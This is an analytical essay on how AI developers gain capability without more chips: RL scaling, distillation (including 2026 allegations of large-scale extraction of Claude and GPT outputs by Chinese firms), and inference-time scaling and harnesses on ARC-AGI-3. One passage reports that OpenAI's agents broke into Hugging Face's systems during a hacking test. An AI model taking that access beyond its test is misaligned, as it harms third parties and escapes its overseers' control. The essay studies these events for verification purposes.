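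Epoch AI estimated that new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would give the same performance. Epoch AI says the tenfold figure is rough, is based on limited data, and varies with the test.

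OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments and more compute for each attempt, and OpenAI didn't have enough good training problems. It was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that from OpenAI's point of view GPT-4.5's weakness at programming was "a big disaster."

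GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite using less training compute, so even exact FLOP counts for both models would not have predicted the gain. OpenAI's spending on research compute was a better indicator, nearly doubling from 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, with a larger share going to experiments.

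Researchers had a measure for gains like these before reasoning models existed. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement as a given post-training technique:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from a technique can be measured as the factor by which training compute would have to increase for an otherwise similar model to match the improved model without the technique. From published results on methods such as tool use, better prompts and choosing among several answers, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods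 gave a gain of about tenfold. A single number can mislead, though, because R1's scores suggest a much larger gain for competition mathematics than for software repair.

Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to take up a larger share of training compute. It cited an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

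That prediction seems to have come true. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from the number of chips how long the run lasted or how OpenAI divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

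### What a larger run buys

How much a developer gains by enlarging a reinforcement-learning run is less certain than the same question about pre-training. The most careful public experiments are those of Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the share of held-out problems the model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

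R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, R_max is the highest score the method can reach, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B were 1, for example, a run using ten times C_mid would achieve 91% of the possible gain, and one using a hundred times C_mid would achieve 99%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and its predictions closely matched the results when they continued to 100,000 chip-hours.

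The same paper also reports that the ceiling, R_max, depends on software. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% without using extra chips. As with pre-training methods, the gains overlap, and this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when combined with the paper's other improvements.

A small group could repeat this research without attracting attention, since 1,000 comparable chips would provide 400,000 chip-hours in 17 days. The predictable curve also helps, because researchers can often tell early in a run which method will perform best. But the size of the base model still matters. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Developers that can afford large pre-training runs therefore get more from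 the method, and most of them have visible data centres.

Ord is more pessimistic about larger runs. On OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference, the computation spent on each answer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much of it. A later OpenAI chart, which continues to o3, shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000. Ord combines this with other researchers' estimates of what inference is worth relative to training. He concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

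Ord thinks developers could accept such poor returns only because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds 9% to total compute. Going from 10% to 100% raises the new total by 82%, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its model Grok 4 had already reached 100%. Ord expected the other leading companies to get there soon, and thought one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling."

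Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the evidence thin. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and a slope can change when algorithms improve. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with the method DeepSeek had used, though these runs were far smaller than o1's. If OpenAI's slope had also doubled, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, and extra reinforcement learning would help as much as extra inference. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to save on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total cost.

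Two recent papers give reasons for caution about any single rule for scaling RL. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the returns to RL depend on how the base model and the training problems fit together as well as on total compute. Some good settings were still predictable. For example, the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best use of compute in a game environment called Craftax didn't follow one simple law throughout training, and it argues that no such law exists for arbitrary environments. The Craftax result may not carry over to language models, but it makes extrapolating from mathematics problems to other skills look riskier.

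Even without an exact law, one can ask how much of a training budget reinforcement learning should take. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of both kinds of compute:

S = a × ln(P) + b × ln(R)

If each tripling of pre-training compute adds a to capability and each tripling of reinforcement-learning compute adds b, then capability for a fixed total is highest when reinforcement learning takes the share b / (a + b). Ord's figures imply that b is a third of a, which gives a share of 25%. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that the two triplings were equally useful, which would give 50%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted one formula for both kinds of compute to small models and calculated that the best share grows with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The agreement with Ord's figure may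 be luck, since those models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

By Ord's rate, a developer that raised the share of its compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 25%, without raising the total, would gain as much as it would from using 2.2 times the pre-training compute. That gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error in estimating a site's useful FLOP. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI estimates would be much harder to dismiss as error. Epoch AI's figure includes the first step from a plain model to one that can reason at length, while Ord's covers the increases that followed.

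### How long the runs stay small

Reinforcement learning added little to the leading developers' training compute for about a year, from o1 in September 2024 to roughly the time of Grok 4. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased the compute they used for it about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. They can't do that again, so a frontier developer that wants to do much more reinforcement learning now has to enlarge the whole training run, divert chips from other work, or find better algorithms.

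The runs can still be small when a follower starts from a published base model, as anyone can with DeepSeek's, or when developers have done little reinforcement learning on a skill so far. R1's modest progress at software repair came from a lack of training on it, and according to Epoch AI much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending the method to new domains. Each new domain may have an early phase in which progress takes little compute, as it did in mathematics. A rival government would worry about domains that are both dangerous and easy to grade, such as breaking into computers, where a program can check whether an attack worked. Small runs may be enough to train a model for such a skill, but nobody has published how much compute it takes.

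A large run can also be hard to see if the chips are already installed. In August 2026, reinforcement learning at OpenAI slowed sharply for a while. On August 7, the company said it couldn't rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the official's account, the news came from the company, though the government may have had other sources.

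On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI added that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

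Satellite images would have shown little sign of the two-week training pause that OpenAI reported. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, so the data centres presumably kept giving off heat. Even if one had cooled noticeably, a safety pause would have looked like maintenance or a gap between jobs.

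OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it announced the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A rival that had chosen a reinforcement-learning run of that size as its red line would have needed a source inside the company to learn of the restart that day. OpenAI had reason to announce both the pause and the restart because it had customers and regulators to reassure, but a secret government project would have had no such reason.

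## Distillation from a stronger model

After training R1, DeepSeek had it write solutions to a large set of problems, then trained much smaller models to reproduce those solutions. Training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) is called *distillation*. A developer can distil its own models or someone else's. In 2026, two American developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale. If they are right, a count of a Chinese company's chips will understate how good its models can be.

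### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In the older method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token i a score, z_i, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The number τ is the *temperature*. Suppose the teacher gives three possible words the scores 5, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 77%, 17% and 6%. The order stays the same, but the less likely words get larger probabilities, so the student learns more about how the teacher scores them.

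Ordinary training only shows the student which word came next in some text. The teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable, so the student learns more from each token. It does so by minimizing the loss

L = −τ² × Σ_i p_i(teacher) × log p_i(student)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) explains that a higher temperature shrinks the training signal in proportion to 1/τ², and the factor τ² restores it. Developers can also add an ordinary loss that rewards the correct answer, which helps because a small student usually can't match its teacher exactly.

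The newer method needs only the teacher's answers, which the student trains on as it would any other text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the name "distillation" inaccurate for this method, though most people use it. The older method, matching the teacher's probabilities, generally requires the teacher's weights, so it suits a developer's own models and models with published weights. Any customer can collect a model's text, and the 2026 allegations concern this kind of collection.

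*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers a third method, on-policy distillation, which combines the two. The student writes the text and the teacher corrects it, so the student trains on its own mistakes.

### Why it takes so little compute

A student model can learn from every token of a teacher's solution, unlike from a reinforcement-learning score, and the solution helps even on problems the student could never have solved itself. The student's developer also doesn't have to repeat the experiments and failed runs that went into the teacher.

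According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the usual formula, one pass over that much text with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4×10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100-class chip could do in ten days. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the base model for one of DeepSeek's student models, took about 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 5,000 times as much. Almost all the compute used to make the student therefore went into training a base model that anyone can download.

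The table gives the students' scores on the tests used earlier for R1 and on MATH, an easier mathematics test. The last column is a rough estimate of how many copies of each model could run on the chips that run one copy of R1, assuming the work per token is proportional to active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Copies per copy of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 1 |
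| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 1.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 2.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 5.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 25 |

The 14-billion-parameter student matched the larger DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA and did far better at competition mathematics. The smaller students kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost much of it on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge.

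In early 2025, a group that included Stanford researchers trained a model called s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering. A thousand examples can't have taught it much mathematics, so they probably taught it to use what it already knew.

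The run took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of what the November 2025 draft agreement would allow without approval, so only the agreement's research restrictions could prevent this kind of training.

Gains on single tests overstate how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI estimates that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores. Its evidence on broad ability is loose. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements probably contributed. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. It doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of skills.

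### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The most thorough public experiments concern the older method. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size of both models and the amount of text each one saw, and measured how well the students predicted new text. A formula of this kind fitted the results to within about 1%:

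L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the errors of the student and the teacher, N is the student's size, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The bracket resembles the Chinchilla law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The teacher's size and training affect L_S only through L_T.

The factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. In a hypothetical example, if a teacher's error falls from 2.40 to 2.20 but its student's shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.35, the student's error rises from 2.50 to 2.55. Busbridge and colleagues found that students with too little capacity or training can get worse as the teacher improves, an effect called the *capacity gap*. A developer with few chips may therefore get a better student by distilling from a good model than from the best one.

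They also found that when someone has already spent the compute to train a teacher, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training is better. If the developer has to train the teacher too, and wants only one student, ordinary training is always better.

The results may not carry over to students that learn from written reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues measured errors in predicting web text, and according to the 2026 survey, the training text in on-policy distillation changes as the student learns.

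### The allegations of 2026

In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs for distillation. According to The News International, DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in breach of its terms. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The requests focused on programming and on using tools to carry out long tasks. In some, Claude graded answers to provide scores for another model's reinforcement learning.

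The numbers had grown by October, when Anthropic named seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked a core group of the accounts to people connected with Moonshot. Later in October, The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that none of the companies had confirmed the claim.

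The US government has largely backed the companies. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems. A House committee had just advanced a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table". On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory.

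Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. Anthropic says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also says that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. But Anthropic hasn't published the logs, so outsiders can't check any of this.

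It is harder to know what the companies did with the answers, or how much their models improved. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure and to study model design, so some of the 151 million exchanges may never have become training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI in general. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to improvement, since s1 improved a great deal with a thousand.

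Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation. A critique from Fudan University describes the accusations as the start of a new round of technology controls, which it attributes to American unease about China's progress, particularly its open models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the February accusations for Fortune, described a long-running debate about when standard practice becomes fraud. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models, but it objects to using a competitor's model without permission. That is mainly a matter of contract, and no court has ruled on it. The accusers also compete with the accused, and Anthropic uses the distillation campaigns to argue for export controls it already supported. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason to want the logs published.

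The training step of distillation on this scale needs few advanced chips. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million would come to about 1.2 trillion tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them once would take about 2.6×10²³ FLOP, or a week on 1,000 H100-class chips. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. But a company needs many more chips to make a good base model beforehand or to do its own reinforcement learning afterward, so export controls probably limit those steps more than the distillation itself.

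### The record in the provider's logs

Unlike better algorithms and reinforcement learning, distillation from someone else's model leaves a record, because the provider of that model sees every request. Anthropic says it looks for very large numbers of similar requests, from many coordinated accounts, aimed at one narrow skill. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic's logs provided some warning of a coming capability as well as evidence afterwards.

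The record belongs to a private company and covers only the traffic to that company's models, while the distillers spread their requests over several providers. It includes the answers a developer collected but not the training that followed. Developers can also distil a published model on their own chips, in which case no provider has a record of it.

Providers can use their logs to block the practice too. Anthropic says new defences have cut extraction by 90% to 99%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. It expects extractors and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and admits it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences. The Information's sources said the restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI's models.

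### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In a study by Busbridge and colleagues, where the teacher could be smaller than the student, some students predicted text better than their teachers. But ordinary training would do at least as well with enough compute, so a developer that has enough compute to train a student better than every existing model gains little from distilling it this way.

A developer could more plausibly overtake the leader by distilling first and then improving the model with its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did something similar with R1 when it alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks developers need large-scale reinforcement learning anyway to get models that reason well across many settings. A developer that uses less compute to catch up has more left for that training.

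But the saving ends at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute might reach the leader's level using a fifth of the usual compute, but it would then have to make the next advance without that saving, on a tenth of the chips. Meanwhile, the leader will have moved on and can keep its best model private, leaving the follower nothing stronger to distill from. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios similarly conceded in his memo that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals.

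By Epoch AI's count, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Judging from released models, distillation therefore seems to help developers catch up. For MAIM, this means distillation can erode a lead undetected but is unlikely to create a decisive one.

### The four-month lag of open models

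Many of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so people sometimes use the gap between open and closed models to measure what distillation achieves. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, its analysts took the best open model and looked for the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. When they instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

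Even six months may understate the lag. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI adds that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the newest open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, which they say was never true of R1.

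The lag in hacking skills matters more to a government worried about attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that its successor, GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3.

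Compute alone doesn't explain such a short lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6×10²⁵, or 11 times as much. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at the frontier rates of six to ten times a year, would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 to 3 in that time, which leaves a factor of about four or five unexplained.

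Epoch AI expects distillation to save about that much, and Moonshot is one of the companies accused of it, but other explanations are possible. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be much smaller. Moonshot could also have tuned its model to the benchmarks, or learned from published research and from staff who changed employers. Several companies matched o1 within months of its release, sometimes with several times less training compute.

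Anthropic's new defences offer a rough test. If distillation accounts for much of open models' progress, and other providers also tighten access, the lag should grow over the following months. If the lag stays at four to seven months, the other explanations look more likely.

### More copies on the same chips

A developer can also distil its own best model into a smaller one and run more copies of it on the hardware it already has. In the table of R1's students, the 7-billion-parameter student scores 55.5% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, but it needs about a fifth of R1's computation per token, so the same chips could run about five copies of it. If a program can check the answers and both models write about the same amount, the five copies would together produce 3.7 times as many correct answers as R1. Most of the extra answers would be to the easier problems, because copies of a weak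 model tend to fail on the same hard ones.

Commercial developers lose less than this. OpenAI's "mini" models answer much faster than the full versions, which suggests they have several times fewer parameters. Yet people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini, without a score to guide them, preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The small models do noticeably worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

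For a developer that wants AI systems to do research, distillation has much the same effect as buying more chips. If a distilled model is nearly as good at the work and needs a quarter of the compute to run, a data centre that held 10,000 copies can now hold 40,000, with no new equipment outside. Distillation is short compared with training the teacher, and because the developer owns both models, no other company has a log of it.

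## Spending more computation on each answer

*Inference-time scaling* means getting better results from a trained model by using more computation on each task. For example, a developer that can run 40,000 copies of a model at once can put a hundred of them on the same problem, or let one copy work on it for much longer. This needs no new training run, and the developer can do it on the chips that already serve its customers. But those chips have limited capacity, so using more computation on some questions means answering fewer overall.

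### Longer reasoning, more attempts and agents

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the network, so reasoning ten times as long takes at least ten times the computation. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use the extra length well, and developers now offer the same model with several "reasoning effort" settings.

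A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and, if nothing can check the answers, keep the most common one. This works when the right answer is the most common and the mistakes differ from each other. If a model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer half the time, extra attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

With a reliable checker, a single success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

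P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of solving it in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Extra attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as with computer code and formal proofs. No such program exists for essays, and a second model acting as judge may choose the wrong one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that extra computation helps with tasks that need methodical reasoning or take people a long time.

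Go shows how much extra computation per move can help. Ord cites Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations before each move. The same network had a rating of 3,055 without searching. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

On longer tasks, a developer can turn the model into an agent that takes many steps. The scaffolding around the model, or *harness*, runs its code, returns the results and may let it hand parts of the work to other copies. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its attempt at one task using feedback, as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness must also manage what the model remembers. One method is *compaction*,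 which replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter version.

### Why the gains shrink

Scores usually rise with the logarithm of the computation used, so each tenfold increase raises them by about the same amount. One reason is that tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Suppose a test has four tasks, which a model solves on average once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. With ten attempts at each, it solves 0.8 tasks on average. With a hundred it solves 1.7, and with a thousand, 2.7. Each tenfold increase adds about one task, as long as there are harder ones left to solve.

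Because a score can't go above 100%, researchers often work with its odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The relationship is then roughly

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where Y is the share of tasks solved, C is the computation spent on each, and b measures how much a tenfold increase helps. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, fitted a similar formula to the price of running many models on standard tests. If their logarithms are base 10, as their other figures imply, a model that costs ten times as much to run has about 1.8 times the odds of answering a GPQA question correctly, and about 4.5 times the odds on competition mathematics. That would take a score of 60% to about 73% on the first test and 87% on the second. These figures compare different models, so part of the difference comes from larger models and not from longer reasoning.

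The gains also level off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 97.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test at both its "high" and "max" settings, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its score rose from 88.3% at "high" to 90.4% at "max". Ord says that performance often stops improving after a few orders of magnitude of added computation, and that raising the limit takes substantial research.

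### o3 at two levels of compute

The best-known demonstration came in December 2024, when OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for most people but that earlier language models had mostly failed. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved about 5% of them. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives the results on 100 unpublished puzzles.

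| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The test shows the effect of extra compute unusually clearly because the model stayed the same. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so almost all the extra compute went to more attempts. Using about 172 times the compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. In the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4.

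The dollar figures are less certain because the foundation has changed them as OpenAI published new prices. The current figures use the rate for a later product, o3-pro. They also come from a preview that OpenAI had trained on some of the foundation's public puzzles, and OpenAI later released a different version. At the time, a person would do the same puzzle for about $5.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

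A newer pair of scores looks similar but has a different cause. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September the foundation published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the scores and, to the nearest $100, the total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

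| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

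In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses OpenAI's compaction for long games. With the adapter, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run cost 28% less. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

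So the 37-point difference does not come from more spending. Even within the Standard harness, the maximum effort setting was the cheapest of the six, probably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves, and each move costs money.

Better models account for another part of the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. That evaluation cost close to $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Astra scored eight times as high there for about 30% more money. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that rerunning Sol with retained reasoning and compaction roughly tripled its score with fewer output tokens.

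François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if they were not made for the test and every customer can use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he also wants companies to state the settings and the cost. His rule makes sense for comparing products, but an inspector has a harder problem. Someone who had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have concluded that it failed more than a third of the test, when it could pass nearly all of it with software its developer already had. That software is a clear example of the scaffolding Abecassis warned about, and it took less computation.

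A jump of this size won't happen on every task. ARC-AGI-3 is played over many turns, so a model that forgets what it has learned does badly. But when researchers tested AI on open conjectures about number sequences, adding subagents, persistent memory and a library of papers to a basic agent made no difference to its accuracy.

### Open mathematics problems at a fixed price

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős gives a better idea of what money buys on unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

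*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures. Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The extra solutions show that spending helps, as Adamczewski and Bloom say, but they don't show how fast the returns fall, because the budgets, the agent and the number of attempts all changed at once.

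| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the money spent. Nearly all the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. If those 56 were all equally hard, a success rate above 2% per attempt would be unlikely after so many failures. Some are surely harder than others, and for some the chance may be close to zero at any price the researchers could afford. So someone with one particular problem can't tell in advance whether spending a hundred times as much would solve it.

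Such results are sensitive to the budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at Sol's rates, and attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. In that run, Astra disproved conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the disproof because it exceeded the intended budget.

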